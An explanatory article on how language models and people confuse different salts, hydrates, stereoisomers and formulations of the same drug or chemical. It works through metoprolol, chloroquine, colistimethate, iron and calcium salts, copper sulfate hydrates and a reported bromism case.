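# How language models confuse salts, hydrates, stereoisomers and formulations of the same drug or chemical

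## How one drug name comes to cover several substances and products

Most drugs and many laboratory chemicals exist in several forms that share one short name. Two products with the same name may contain different salts of the drug, or the same salt in tablets that dissolve at different speeds. Language models can get the name right but confuse the forms. The answer then reads well but may give the dose or legal status of a different form.

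Metoprolol is a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. In the United States, "metoprolol 50 mg" can mean at least two tablets. Lopressor contains metoprolol tartrate, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for that brand (2023). The 50 mg Toprol-XL tablet contains 47.5 mg of metoprolol succinate, equivalent to 50 mg of the tartrate, according to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Toprol-XL (2023). A 50 mg tablet of either brand contains about 39 mg of metoprolol itself.

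Toprol-XL releases its drug over the whole day, and the peak blood level after a once-daily dose averages a quarter to a half of the peak after a corresponding dose of conventional metoprolol. So somebody who asks for "metoprolol 50 mg" has specified neither the salt nor the speed of release. American prescribers can usually infer one from the other, since the tartrate tablets are immediate-release and the succinate tablets extended-release. The slow release comes from the many small controlled-release pellets inside a Toprol-XL tablet, not from the salt, since both salts dissolve readily in water.

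### What the forms are

The *active moiety* is the part of a drug molecule responsible for its effect, without the counter-ion or water that accompanies it in the solid. In both metoprolol tablets, the active moiety is metoprolol. The legal definition in FDA's *Naming of Drug Products Containing Salt Drug Substances* (2015) also excludes any part that makes the drug an ester. An ester forms when an organic group replaces a hydrogen atom in an acid (Congressional Research Service, *Defining Active Ingredient*). For esters, the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), whose titles for drug products usually become their official US names, names the whole compound. The term therefore has two official meanings, which agree about salts but differ on esters.

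Many drugs are bases, meaning they pick up a hydrogen ion from an acid. The neutral drug is called the *free base*. When it reacts with an acid, the charged drug and the charged remainder of the acid, its counter-ion, form a solid called a *salt*. The local anaesthetic lidocaine is used in both forms. The free base dissolves poorly in water and goes into skin patches, while the hydrochloride dissolves well and goes into injections. A salt can contain unequal numbers of drug and acid units. For example, metoprolol tartrate has two units of metoprolol for each unit of tartaric acid, according to an older *Lopressor Prescribing Information*. Acidic drugs also form salts, often with a metal, as in ibuprofen sodium.

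A *hydrate* is a solid that holds a fixed number of water molecules per unit of the compound. The blue copper sulfate used in school chemistry lessons is a pentahydrate, with five water molecules per unit. Heating drives off the water and leaves a white powder that weighs over a third less.

*Stereoisomers* have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Quinine, a malaria drug, and quinidine, a heart rhythm drug, are stereoisomers with separate names. *Enantiomers* are two stereoisomers that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. They melt at the same temperature and dissolve equally well in water, but the body's proteins are also handed and may bind one enantiomer much more tightly than the other. A *racemate* is an equal mixture of two enantiomers. The antidepressant citalopram is a racemate, and manufacturers sell one of its enantiomers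 alone as escitalopram. Metoprolol is also a racemate, so the request for 50 mg also doesn't specify whether the racemate or a single enantiomer is meant. This matters only where manufacturers also sell S-metoprolol alone, as some do in India.

A *formulation* is the finished product that contains the active ingredient. Formulations of the same substance can differ in their carrier and in how fast they release the drug. Metoprolol tartrate comes in 50 and 100 mg tablets and in 5 mg ampoules for injection. The liver breaks down about half of a swallowed dose before it reaches the general circulation, and an injection into a vein avoids that loss.

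### How the names are built

The short name usually comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose experts choose an *international nonproprietary name* (INN) for a new drug substance. WHO's *Guidance on the Use of International Nonproprietary Names (INNs) for Pharmaceutical Substances* (2017) gives a total of some 9,300 INNs, with about 160 more each year. WHO normally names only the active part of the molecule, so that each new salt or ester does not need a separate entry. Manufacturers and regulators then add the salt word themselves to form a modified INN, such as oxacillin sodium from the INN oxacillin.

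WHO's *International Nonproprietary Names Modified* (2006) gives the rules for these additions. For a basic drug, the salt word follows the INN and the hydrate word follows the salt, as in the anti-nausea drug ondansetron hydrochloride dihydrate. Where the chemical name of the counter-ion is unwieldy, WHO supplies a short word, such as besilate for benzenesulfonate. Another short word, hyclate, stands for hydrogen chloride, ethanol and water in a 2:1:1 ratio, as in the common antibiotic doxycycline hyclate.

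Some older INNs name the salt rather than the active substance alone. Levothyroxine sodium, the thyroid hormone, received its INN before WHO adopted the present rule in 1975, so its INN includes the salt, and plain "levothyroxine" counts as the modified version.

The name of a stereoisomer depends largely on which form was named first. According to WHO, an INN does not routinely indicate stereochemistry. Ibuprofen is the INN of a racemate, remoxipride that of a levo isomer and butopamine that of a dextro isomer, but the names don't show this. WHO adds a prefix to the existing name only when another form later needs one, as with dexibuprofen and racepinefrine. The prefixes are: lev- or levo- for the isomer that rotates polarised light to the left, dex- for the one that rotates it to the right, and rac- or race- for the racemate. The es- in escitalopram follows another convention, which labels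 the arrangement around an atom R or S. The direction of rotation does not determine this label (levofloxacin is an S enantiomer, levocetirizine an R). Since an INN without a prefix may belong to a single isomer, a program should not treat a missing prefix as evidence of a racemate.

WHO's naming rules cover only the substance. Manufacturers add the endings on product names, such as ER for extended release, and they have no single standard set. *Slow Down* (Amato and Schiff, 2018), a commentary on a fatal medication error, lists SR, ER, SA, XL, XR and CD, all for products that release their drug slowly. A product with no ending in its name isn't necessarily an ordinary tablet. Depakote ER is an extended-release form of the epilepsy drug divalproex sodium, but plain Depakote is a delayed-release form, according to Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory.

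A *form qualifier* is any word, prefix, suffix or symbol that identifies the form, such as "succinate", "dihydrate", "es-" or "XL". The *parent name* is the short name that several forms share.

### How the qualifiers disappear

People drop every kind of qualifier in everyday use. A nurse who gives ondansetron hydrochloride dihydrate writes "ondansetron" in the notes, and a chemist asks a colleague for "copper sulfate" without specifying the hydrate. Dexamfetamine becomes "amphetamine", and Toprol-XL becomes "Toprol". The habit persists because the listener or reader can usually tell from the setting which substance or product is meant.

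Prescriptions omit the formulation often enough that the resulting errors have been studied. *Confusion about metoprolol prescriptions*, a note for clinicians from Prescriber Insights, warns that a prescription for plain "metoprolol" leaves the pharmacist unsure which formulation to dispense. In an analysis cited by Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, Lesar examined 402 prescribing errors involving dosage forms and found that in 280 of them (70 percent), the prescriber had failed to specify a controlled-release product.

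Since May 2013, USP's policy has been to title new US drug products by the active moiety and leave out the salt. In FDA's invented example, the product is "newdrug tablets", 100 mg, although each tablet contains 123.7 mg of newdrug hydrochloride, and the salt appears elsewhere on the label. The policy makes the name and strength refer to the same thing, and it lets a doctor who moves a patient from an injection to a tablet compare the doses even if the salts differ. USP makes exceptions where the salt matters clinically, as with lithium carbonate, and it has mostly left older names alone, so pharmacists see both conventions on the front of packages.

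### Stricter identifiers, and what a language model reads

Chemists and software developers use identifiers that are more precise than drug names. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of text, such as `CC(C)NCC(O)COc1ccc(CCOC)cc1` for metoprolol. A counter-ion or water molecule goes after a full stop, and an @ sign at an atom specifies its handedness. An InChIKey is a 27-character code that software computes from the structure. Its first 14 letters depend on which atoms connect to which, and the next block includes the stereochemistry, so two enantiomers share the first block and differ in the second. Neither identifier describes the tablet, so pharmacies and hospitals use terminology codes from curated lists such as RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of drug names. In RxNorm, an ingredient, its salt and a particular tablet can each have a number.

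A language model reads text as *tokens*, short strings of characters that are often parts of words. "Succinate" or "XL" becomes one or a few tokens, with no built-in mark that it changes which substance or product the sentence is about.

### Right name, wrong form

The best-known confusions between drug names involve unrelated drugs with similar spellings, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. A pharmacist who knows the patient's illness has a fair chance of noticing such an error. An error in the form is harder to notice because the parent name is correct, the drug suits the illness, and even the number of milligrams may match the patient's records. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, includes metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate, two salts of the same drug, in its list of confusable drug names, so a count of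 errors based on that list can mix both kinds of error.

Amato and Schiff describe a hospital error in which a patient received the wrong salt of metoprolol. The patient, a 65-year-old man with heart failure, took 300 mg of metoprolol succinate at home. On admission, a doctor meant to order extended-release metoprolol, according to the doctor's notes, but ordered 300 mg of the tartrate, which the patient received as a single dose. The first entry in the ordering software was "Metoprolol Tab", which meant the tartrate. The succinate appeared as "Metoprolol \*Do Not Crush\* SA", where SA stood for "sustained action", though a hurried reader could take it for "short acting". The man's heart stopped that night and he died. The hospital's reviewers believed that the error contributed to his death. How much it contributed is harder to judge, because he was already in decompensated heart failure,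 which the FDA labels for both forms list as a contraindication.

The order was a *false merge*, the mistake of treating two forms as the same when the task requires distinguishing them. The opposite mistake, a *false split*, is treating two forms as different when the task requires grouping them. The names alone aren't enough to identify either mistake, because the same two forms may need to be grouped for one purpose and distinguished for another. The FDA labels for Lopressor and Toprol-XL contain several examples.

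| Task | Tartrate and succinate tablets | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check for an allergy to metoprolol | Together | The active moiety is the same |
| Check for an interaction with fluoxetine | Together | Fluoxetine can double metoprolol levels from either tablet |
| Set the total daily dose after a switch to Toprol-XL | Together | The daily total stays the same |
| Decide how much to give at once | Apart | The immediate-release tablet produces a much higher peak |
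| Find a product approved for heart failure | Apart | Only Toprol-XL has that approval |

Merging is often right, most plainly in allergy checks. A patient who has reacted to metoprolol should get neither the succinate nor the tartrate tablet. If a program recorded the reaction under "metoprolol succinate" and then allowed an order for the tartrate, that would be a dangerous false split. But both labels also rule out the drug for people hypersensitive to any other component of the product. If an inactive ingredient present in only one of the tablets caused the reaction, the check has to distinguish between them.

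Regulators also treat different salts of a drug as the same or different depending on the purpose. FDA wants most new products named by their moiety, but a company seeking approval for a generic copy must still show that the copy has the same active ingredient as the original, including the salt. An intermediate category, "pharmaceutical alternatives", covers products that contain the same therapeutic moiety but may differ in salt, ester, amount or dosage form, according to a definition on file with the Maryland General Assembly. Its examples include 250 mg capsules of tetracycline hydrochloride and 250 mg capsules of tetracycline phosphate complex.

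## Salts and free bases: when the same number of milligrams is a different dose

The counter-ion adds weight to a salt but in most drugs has no therapeutic effect, so 100 mg of a salt contains less drug than 100 mg of the free base. The difference is often 10 or 20 percent, which many patients would never notice. For at least one injectable antibiotic it is more than twofold, and a mix-up between the salt and base doses has contributed to a death.

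### Converting between salt and base

The conversion uses molar mass (M), the mass in grams of one mole, which is a fixed number of molecules. Anyone can work it out by adding up the atomic masses in the chemical formula. Then:

**mass of salt = mass of base × M(salt) / (n × M(base))**

Here n is the number of base molecules in one formula unit, the smallest group of molecules and ions with the salt's overall composition.

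The antidepressant trazodone forms a 1:1 salt with hydrogen chloride. Trazodone has a molar mass of 371.9 g/mol and its hydrochloride 408.3 g/mol, so 100 mg of trazodone corresponds to 109.8 mg of the hydrochloride (408.3 / 371.9 = 1.098). An American 50 mg tablet contains 50 mg of the hydrochloride, which is 45.5 mg of trazodone.

Albuterol, the asthma drug that most other countries call salbutamol, forms a 2:1 salt with sulfuric acid. Two albuterol molecules (239.3 each) and one of sulfuric acid (98.1) have a combined molecular weight of 576.7. With n = 2, the factor is 576.7 / (2 × 239.3) = 1.205. A common US inhaler delivers 90 micrograms of albuterol per puff, which is 90 × 1.205 = 108 micrograms of the sulfate, and manufacturers print this figure too. Leaving out n doubles the result to 217 micrograms.

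Here n is the number of base molecules in each formula unit of the salt, however many acid molecules there are. In the phosphate salt of the malaria drug chloroquine, each formula unit contains one chloroquine molecule and two phosphoric acid molecules, so n is 1. For an acidic drug, the same formula works with the free acid in place of the free base. The metal in such a salt replaces a hydrogen atom, so M(salt) is slightly less than the molar masses of the acid and the metal added together.

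The factor for converting between free base and salt depends on the drug's molar mass as well as the counter-ion. In FDA's "newdrug" example, 100 mg of drug corresponds to 123.7 mg of hydrochloride, but in a second invented example in the same guidance, 10 mg corresponds to 10.5 mg. Hydrogen chloride makes up a larger share of the salt when the drug molecule is small. If each salt is 1:1, the first drug has a molar mass of about 154 g/mol and the second about 730 g/mol. A program that added the same percentage for every hydrochloride would get at least one of these conversions wrong.

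### Which substance the milligrams refer to

To convert one mass into the other with the formula, a reader has to know which one is on the package. Canada Health Infoway's *Substance-Strength Set for the NTP*, part of the documentation for Canada's drug terminology, uses the term *basis of strength* for the substance whose mass is given, either the salt or the active moiety. The basis is the salt for the trazodone tablet and the moiety for the albuterol inhaler, but this difference isn't visible in the phrases "trazodone 50 mg" and "albuterol 90 micrograms".

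Sometimes the basis changes within one brand. Infoway's examples include Dilantin, a brand of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, whose capsules contain phenytoin sodium while the suspension contains phenytoin itself. Phenytoin has a molar mass of 252.3 g/mol and its sodium salt 274.3 g/mol, so 300 mg of the salt contains 276 mg of phenytoin. A patient who moves from 300 mg a day in capsules to 300 mg a day of suspension therefore gets 8.7 percent more phenytoin. This matters more than it would with most medicines because the liver enzymes that clear phenytoin work close to their limit at ordinary doses, so a small increase in dose can raise the blood level by much more than 8.7 percent.

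The worst labels name the salt but give the strength as the amount of active moiety. FDA's video for pharmacists, *USP Salt Policy (December 2014)* (2014), describes reports of patients who received incorrect doses because someone hadn't understood that the strength referred to the active moiety. USP's 2013 naming policy is meant to prevent such errors.

When the name and strength refer to the moiety, the salt appears in an *equivalency statement*. FDA's model wording for a capsule is "New Drug 10 mg (equivalent to 10.5 mg New Drug Hydrochloride USP)". FDA wants this statement on the container, the carton and in the prescribing information. The guidance is formally a recommendation, but a company that departs from the official USP name risks a charge of misbranding. Where FDA allows an exception, the name and strength refer to the salt, and the equivalency statement gives the amount of moiety.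 Either way, the statement includes both names and both masses, and a person or program converting a dose should start from it.

FDA allows the salt to stay in the name for several reasons:

- The whole salt matters to the treatment, as with lithium carbonate, potassium chloride, magnesium sulfate, and iron and calcium salts.
- The salt changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes the drug, enough to influence which product a doctor picks.
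- The product brings along enough sodium, potassium or other metal to affect, for example, a patient with heart failure or kidney disease.
- There is good evidence that the counter-ion itself could do harm.
- An older product in the same line already uses the salt name, or a closely related product has a record of medication errors.

Because of the exception for older product lines, the approval date alone doesn't show whether a drug's strength refers to the salt or the free base. If a company sold a tablet under the salt name before 2013 and adds a capsule today, FDA can let the capsule follow the old convention. The guidance also doesn't cover nonprescription drugs or biological products.

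### Iron, calcium and chloroquine

With iron and calcium supplements, doctors usually care about the mass of the metal, which they call *elemental* iron or calcium. The formula still applies, with the metal in place of the base. These figures come from the molar masses:

| Salt and amount | Metal it supplies | Metal as share of mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrous sulfate (heptahydrate), 325 mg | 65 mg iron | 20% |
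| Ferrous fumarate, 325 mg | 107 mg iron | 33% |
| Ferrous gluconate (dihydrate), 325 mg | 38 mg iron | 12% |
| Calcium carbonate, 1,250 mg | 500 mg calcium | 40% |
| Calcium chloride (dihydrate), 1,000 mg | 273 mg calcium | 27% |
| Calcium gluconate (anhydrous), 1,000 mg | 93 mg calcium | 9% |

Three iron tablets labeled "325 mg" can differ almost threefold in iron content. The two calcium salts that hospitals inject differ about as much in calcium, so an order for "calcium 1 g" is ambiguous, which matters in an emergency. Confusing the metal with its salt causes an even larger error. If a doctor wants 65 mg of elemental iron and the patient takes 65 mg of ferrous sulfate, the patient gets 13 mg of iron, a fifth of the intended dose. Conversely, it would take five 325 mg ferrous sulfate tablets to provide 325 mg of elemental iron. FDA's first exception therefore makes sense, because "iron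 325 mg" without the salt is much less informative than "trazodone 50 mg".

Chloroquine phosphate has an unusually heavy counter-ion for an ordinary drug. The factor is 515.9 / 319.9 = 1.61, so a 500 mg tablet of the phosphate contains 310 mg of chloroquine by calculation. US manufacturers round this to 300 mg. Malaria guidelines often give the dose as base, while the large number on an American bottle is the phosphate, and the resulting error can run either way. Using the rounded figure:

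- A doctor means 500 mg of the phosphate, and the pharmacist reads it as base. The patient gets 833 mg of the phosphate, two-thirds too much.
- A doctor means 300 mg of base, and the pharmacist reads it as the phosphate. The patient gets 180 mg of base, 40 percent too little.

The overdose is more alarming because a useful dose of chloroquine is close to one that disturbs the heart's rhythm. The underdose may leave malaria untreated.

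### Colistimethate: one vial, three numbers

Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors had largely stopped using because it damages the kidneys. They returned to it as bacteria became resistant to newer drugs. For injection they use colistimethate sodium, a *prodrug*, meaning an inactive compound that the body converts into the active one. Each molecule is colistin with five extra chemical groups attached, each with its own sodium ion, so it isn't a simple salt of colistin.

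According to the US label text on DrugCentral, an online drug database, each vial of "Colistimethate for Injection" contains the equivalent of 150 mg of colistin base activity. The product is named after the prodrug, but its strength is stated as the active drug, which is the mismatch that the 2013 policy was written to prevent in new products. The same vial can also be correctly described as containing 360 mg of colistimethate sodium or 4.5 million international units (IU), according to the review *Colistin Resistance*.

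The vial's 360 mg of colistimethate sodium is 2.4 times its 150 mg of colistin base activity, and the molar-mass formula doesn't produce that ratio. The label gives colistimethate sodium a molecular weight of about 1,750, and the main component of colistin has one of about 1,170. The formula would give a factor of 1.5 and predict 224 mg of colistimethate sodium in the vial, 38 percent less than the real amount. It fails because a "milligram of colistin base activity" is a unit of antibacterial potency. The European Medicines Agency notes in its conversion table that such units have only an approximate relation to the mass of the substance. The factor of 2.4 comes from assigned potencies, which *Colistimethate (Monograph)* gives as 30,000 IU per milligram of colistin and 12,500 IU per milligram of colistimethate sodium. A language model that applied the molar-mass formula using the correct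 structures and made no arithmetic errors would still get the dose wrong.

Hospitals use different conversion factors. UCLA's *Colistin Dosing* uses 2.4, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Colistin Dosing Recommendations and Formulary Guidelines* uses 2.67. Two million IU is 60 mg of base activity by Nebraska's factor and 68 mg by the European table. That difference is small compared with the error from applying no factor.

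Suppose an adult should receive 300 mg of colistin base activity a day. *Colistimethate*, Song's article for infectious disease clinicians, gives this as the US maximum. The dose equals the 9 million IU a day that the European agency recommends for adults with normal kidneys.

| What happens | Colistin base activity | Colistimethate sodium | IU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct daily dose | 300 mg | 720 mg | 9 million |
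| The doctor orders 720 mg, meaning the prodrug, and the pharmacy supplies 720 mg of base activity | 720 mg | 1,728 mg | 21.6 million |
| The doctor orders 300 mg, meaning base activity, and the pharmacy supplies 300 mg of the prodrug | 125 mg | 300 mg | 3.75 million |

In June 2011 the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) issued a national alert after a fatal colistin overdose. The trade magazine Drug Topics reported that a physician ordered the dose in terms of the prodrug, and the hospital dispensed that number of milligrams as colistin base. The monograph also describes an overdose, at about 2.5 times the correct dose. Song adds that the pharmacists and nurses failed to recognise the error. The patient's kidneys failed, and the patient died a few days later. The US label lists kidney failure among the effects of overdose.

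ISMP's president, Michael Cohen, would not release more details because health professionals report such errors in confidence. The public accounts therefore don't give the number of milligrams ordered, the patient's weight or the patient's earlier kidney function. The "2.5 times" figure is close to the ratio between the two units, so it fairly describes the error even without those details.

The alert attributed the confusion partly to journal articles and online resources that give doses in terms of the prodrug. NCC MERP's *Risk of potentially fatal overdose with colistimethate*, a US medication-safety council's notice of the alert, also notes that the vials are labeled "colistimethate", while FDA's website lists "colistimethate sodium". Language models learn from the same mixture of articles, labels and websites. A passage that says "colistin 720 mg daily" may be dangerous if followed in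 an American hospital, even though it may have been correct where it was written.

An underdose is harder to trace, because a patient who gets worse on too little colistin may seem to have a resistant infection. *Evaluating Adherence of Health-Care Team to Standard Guideline of Colistin Use*, a study of intensive care units in Shiraz, Iran, warns of both overdoses and underdoses. It reports that most physicians did not know that European and American products express the dose differently.

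In the United States, prescribers should order the drug as colistin, in milligrams of base activity, and a pharmacist who sees "colistimethate" on an order should call to check. In the European Union, prescribers must use only IU, according to PARI's *Summary of Product Characteristics* for one of these products. Either rule works if everyone in a hospital follows it, but in some places they don't. *Paediatric colistin prescribing practices in South Africa* reports that, of 146 clinicians surveyed, 127 prescribed in IU per kilogram and 19 in milligrams of base activity per kilogram. A bare number of milligrams is therefore not a safe answer to a question about the colistin dose.

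Structured data can have the same fault as the labels. MedPath, a website that republishes FDA product data, lists the active ingredient of one US vial as colistimethate sodium, 150 mg in 2 mL. The package text on the same page gives the strength as 150 mg of colistin base activity. The listing marks this difference only with the code ACTIR, which in FDA's data format means that the strength refers to a reference substance and not to the ingredient in that field. A program that copied the name and quantity but skipped the code would record 150 mg of colistimethate sodium, when the vial holds 360 mg.

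### Whether to write the salt name

ISMP advises against requiring the full chemical name on every prescription, even though a case like colistimethate might seem to call for it. In a column for pharmacists, ISMP describes an electronic prescription for "traZODone HCl 50 mg" tablets that didn't load properly into the pharmacy's system, so a technician had to enter the strength by hand. The technician mistook the last letter of "HCl" for the numeral 1 and entered 150 mg. The patient took the wrong tablets for 90 days before another technician noticed the change in strength at a refill. Nobody reported any harm. When the pharmacy asked for the "HCl" to be removed, the prescriber's software administrator replied that the system couldn't be modified.

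ISMP's guidelines for electronic communication recommend leaving out the salt unless several salts are available or the salt affects how the drug is released, as with metoprolol tartrate and succinate. Trazodone comes only as the hydrochloride, so the pharmacy did not need the "HCl". Leaving it out would also have risked a smaller error. Confusing trazodone with its hydrochloride would change the dose by about 10 percent, whereas the misread letter tripled the strength of each tablet.

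The rule can still leave a dose ambiguous, though. Chloroquine tablets in the United States contain only the phosphate, and the phosphate isn't there to control release, so a prescriber following ISMP's two tests would drop the word "phosphate". But "chloroquine 500 mg" could then mean 500 mg of salt or of base, and that difference is far larger than trazodone's. The tests cover the risk that a pharmacist picks the wrong salt from the shelf, but not the risk that a reader attaches the number to the wrong substance. They also depend on what is for sale in one country at one time, so a drug name that is safe in an American ordering system may be ambiguous in a text that people read worldwide.

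Colistimethate doesn't really support using the full name either, since the American remedy is to write the shorter name, "colistin", and make the number match it. In all the safe practices, everyone who handles the order takes the number to refer to the same substance. With trazodone they do so by convention, even though a "trazodone 50 mg" tablet contains 45.5 mg of trazodone. A database can avoid the trade-off by keeping the salt and the basis of strength in separate fields, so that a stray "l" can't be misread as part of the dose. On a prescription line, ISMP's advice seems right for most drugs, with an added exception for those, like chloroquine, that some sources dose by salt and others by base.

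### Sodium bromide for sodium chloride

The best-known injury linked to a chatbot's advice about a chemical also involved a salt, though not a miscalculated dose. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

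Once he improved, he told the doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. Bromide builds up in the body and causes *bromism*, a poisoning with psychiatric, neurological and skin symptoms. Bromism was common when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. He recovered after fluids, an antipsychotic and three weeks in hospital.

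The two salts share their sodium and differ only in the other ion. The chloride in trazodone hydrochloride mostly just adds weight, whereas the bromide in sodium bromide made the man ill. The error was a false merge, but an unusual one, because neither "sodium chloride" nor "sodium bromide" was missing a qualifier. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning and disinfection jobs, and the mistake was to carry that over to food. The hospital's chloride test had a similar weakness. Its electrode responds to high levels of bromide as if they were chloride, so the first results showed too much chloride in a man whose doctors later concluded that he had too little.

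ChatGPT's role is less certain than many retellings suggest. The man said he had read there that chloride can be swapped with bromide, though according to the case report this was likely meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. The doctors never saw the conversation. They infer from the timing that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they don't know how he phrased his question, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning in the answer. It is also unknown whether the answer named sodium bromide or only bromide.

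The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test makes the man's account plausible but can't confirm it, because the same question can produce different answers and earlier messages in a conversation affect later answers. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's service terms, which rule out use for diagnosis or treatment. Both of the models he might have used are now several generations old, so the case is evidence that this kind of substitution can hurt somebody, but it doesn't show how often a current model would suggest it.

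## Hydrates and free bases in the laboratory: wrong amounts and wrong reactivity

Part of a hydrate's mass is water, so the amount weighed out has to be corrected, as it does when a drug salt is used in place of its free base. Without the correction, the solution has the wrong strength. In some reactions the water or the counter-ion also interferes, so the wrong form fails even when its mass is calculated correctly.

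### Weighing copper sulfate

Copper(II) sulfate has a molar mass of 159.61 g/mol as the white anhydrous powder and 249.69 g/mol as the blue pentahydrate, whose five water molecules add about 18.02 g/mol each. Each formula unit of either solid contains one copper ion.

Suppose a class needs 250 mL of 0.100 M copper sulfate solution (0.100 mol per litre). That takes 0.0250 mol of copper sulfate, and the mass to weigh out depends on whether the bottle contains the anhydrous salt or a hydrate.

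| Solid in the bottle | Molar mass used | Mass weighed | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentahydrate | 249.69 (correct) | 6.24 g | 0.100 M |
| Pentahydrate | 159.61 (wrong) | 3.99 g | 0.064 M |
| Anhydrous | 159.61 (correct) | 3.99 g | 0.100 M |
| Anhydrous | 249.69 (wrong) | 6.24 g | 0.156 M |

Weighing out copper sulfate pentahydrate using the anhydrous molar mass gives 64 percent of the intended copper, and the reverse error gives 156 percent. Any dilution of the solution has the same proportional error. A student who knows the two solids might notice the wrong colour in the bottle, but not after dissolving the solid, because both forms give a blue solution. A program that works only from text can't see the colour of the solid.

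Some hydrates contain more water than salt by weight. Warwick's guide for laboratory biologists, *What is Water of Crystallization?*, gives the example of a protocol that calls for 23.8 g of anhydrous magnesium chloride in 500 mL when the laboratory has only the hexahydrate. The right amount of hexahydrate is 50.8 g, so using 23.8 g would supply less than half the intended magnesium.

The general rule in Cold Spring Harbor Protocols' *Making Solutions from Hydrated Compounds* is to calculate with the formula weight printed on the bottle, which includes the water, and to allow for the volume this water adds. Warwick's 50.8 g contains about 27 g of water, so dissolving it in a full 500 mL makes a solution about 5 percent weaker than the original recipe would. Chemists usually avoid this by dissolving the solid in less water and then topping up to the final volume.

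The wrong hydrate can also shift the pH of a buffer, a solution that holds its pH steady. *DNA Sensing with Whispering Gallery Mode Microlasers* (2025) includes a phosphate buffer made from two 0.1 M stocks. One contains 13.8 g/L of the monobasic sodium salt as its monohydrate (138.0 g/mol), and the other contains 26.8 g/L of the dibasic salt as its heptahydrate (268.0 g/mol). Using 26.8 g/L of the anhydrous dibasic salt (142.0 g/mol) instead would make the second stock 0.19 M and the buffer's pH roughly 0.3 too high. The recipe's printed formulas are missing an oxygen atom, but a careful reader can still tell what to weigh from the hydrate names and molar masses.

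### When the water takes part in the reaction

Water of crystallization is usually harmless in a water-based solution, where it joins the solvent, but it matters in reactions that have to stay dry. One water molecule destroys one unit of a Grignard reagent, a magnesium compound used to make carbon–carbon bonds. Half a gram of copper sulfate pentahydrate holds 0.18 g (10 mmol) of water. If the crystals released all of it, it would destroy 10 mmol of Grignard reagent, about as much as a small teaching experiment needs.

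Even when the mass is corrected, a hydrate may not react like the anhydrous salt. Anhydrous aluminium chloride is a strong catalyst in organic chemistry, but Warwick notes that the hydrated forms are unsuitable for this use. A student who replaced 1.33 g of the anhydrous solid with 2.41 g of the hexahydrate would have the right amount of aluminium but no working catalyst. However, the hexahydrate is the intended aluminium source in *ActMOF* (2026) for making porous solids called metal-organic frameworks, so a model can't rely on a rule such as "always choose the anhydrous salt".

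Many anhydrous powders absorb water from the air, so a bottle's contents can also stop matching its label. Researchers at A-Lab, an automated laboratory, left samples of their powders in the open for 48 hours and counted a weight gain of about 4 percent as significant absorption, according to *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026). They were concerned that damp powders clump and jam automatic handling, but a powder that has gained 4 percent in water also delivers about 4 percent less of the substance than planned.

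Heating can drive the water off again. In *A multi-scale study to unravel the dehydration mechanism of hydrated salts* (2026), researchers grew copper sulfate pentahydrate crystals from solution, left them in an oven at 200 °C overnight and checked the product by Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a material from the light it scatters. Warwick warns that without such a check a chemist probably won't know whether the drying worked. A written procedure with a drying step must also use the hydrate's molar mass before drying and the anhydrous solid's afterwards.

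### A drug hydrate that dissolves slowly

Carbamazepine, which treats epilepsy and a form of facial nerve pain, exists as anhydrous crystals and as a dihydrate. The dihydrate is less soluble in water and generally dissolves more slowly, and the anhydrous form easily converts to it. For *Influence of Carbamazepine Dihydrate on the Preparation of Amorphous Solid Dispersions*, researchers made the dihydrate by stirring anhydrous carbamazepine in water for 48 hours.

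Humid air alone can turn a drug into its hydrate. *The Structure of Liquid and Glassy Carbamazepine* describes an experiment on a glassy form of the drug, which lacks regular crystal order. When the researchers raised the relative humidity from 20 to 80 percent at room temperature, the glass turned into dihydrate crystals, and the change levelled off after about four hours. Ordinary tablets contain crystalline carbamazepine, so they may not change as fast. But the same article cites an FDA report that carbamazepine can lose up to a third of its effectiveness in humid storage.

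Slower dissolution can explain that loss, because less of the drug gets into the blood if the tablet leaves the gut before it has fully dissolved. A tablet that absorbs water still contains all its carbamazepine, so molar masses can't explain the loss. Damp may also harden the tablet, so the dihydrate might not be the only cause.

A reader can't tell from the word "hydrate" which solid dissolves better. Unlike carbamazepine, rhodium chloride is more soluble as a hydrate. Warwick describes the anhydrous salt as insoluble in water and the trihydrate as soluble. Even in crystals without water, the packing of the molecules can affect how fast a solid dissolves. *Polymorph Impact on the Bioavailability and Stability of Poorly Soluble Drugs* compares tablets of the antibiotic oxytetracycline made from two crystal forms. After 30 minutes, about 55 percent of one had dissolved and 95 percent of the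 other. Crystal forms that differ only in packing have the same molar mass, so a weighing calculation can't distinguish them.

### Salts and free amines

Many organic bases are amines, whose nitrogen atom has a spare pair of electrons that can bind a hydrogen ion. In an amine's salt, the nitrogen has already bound a hydrogen ion, so it carries a positive charge. This changes how the compound dissolves, how easily it evaporates and what it reacts with.

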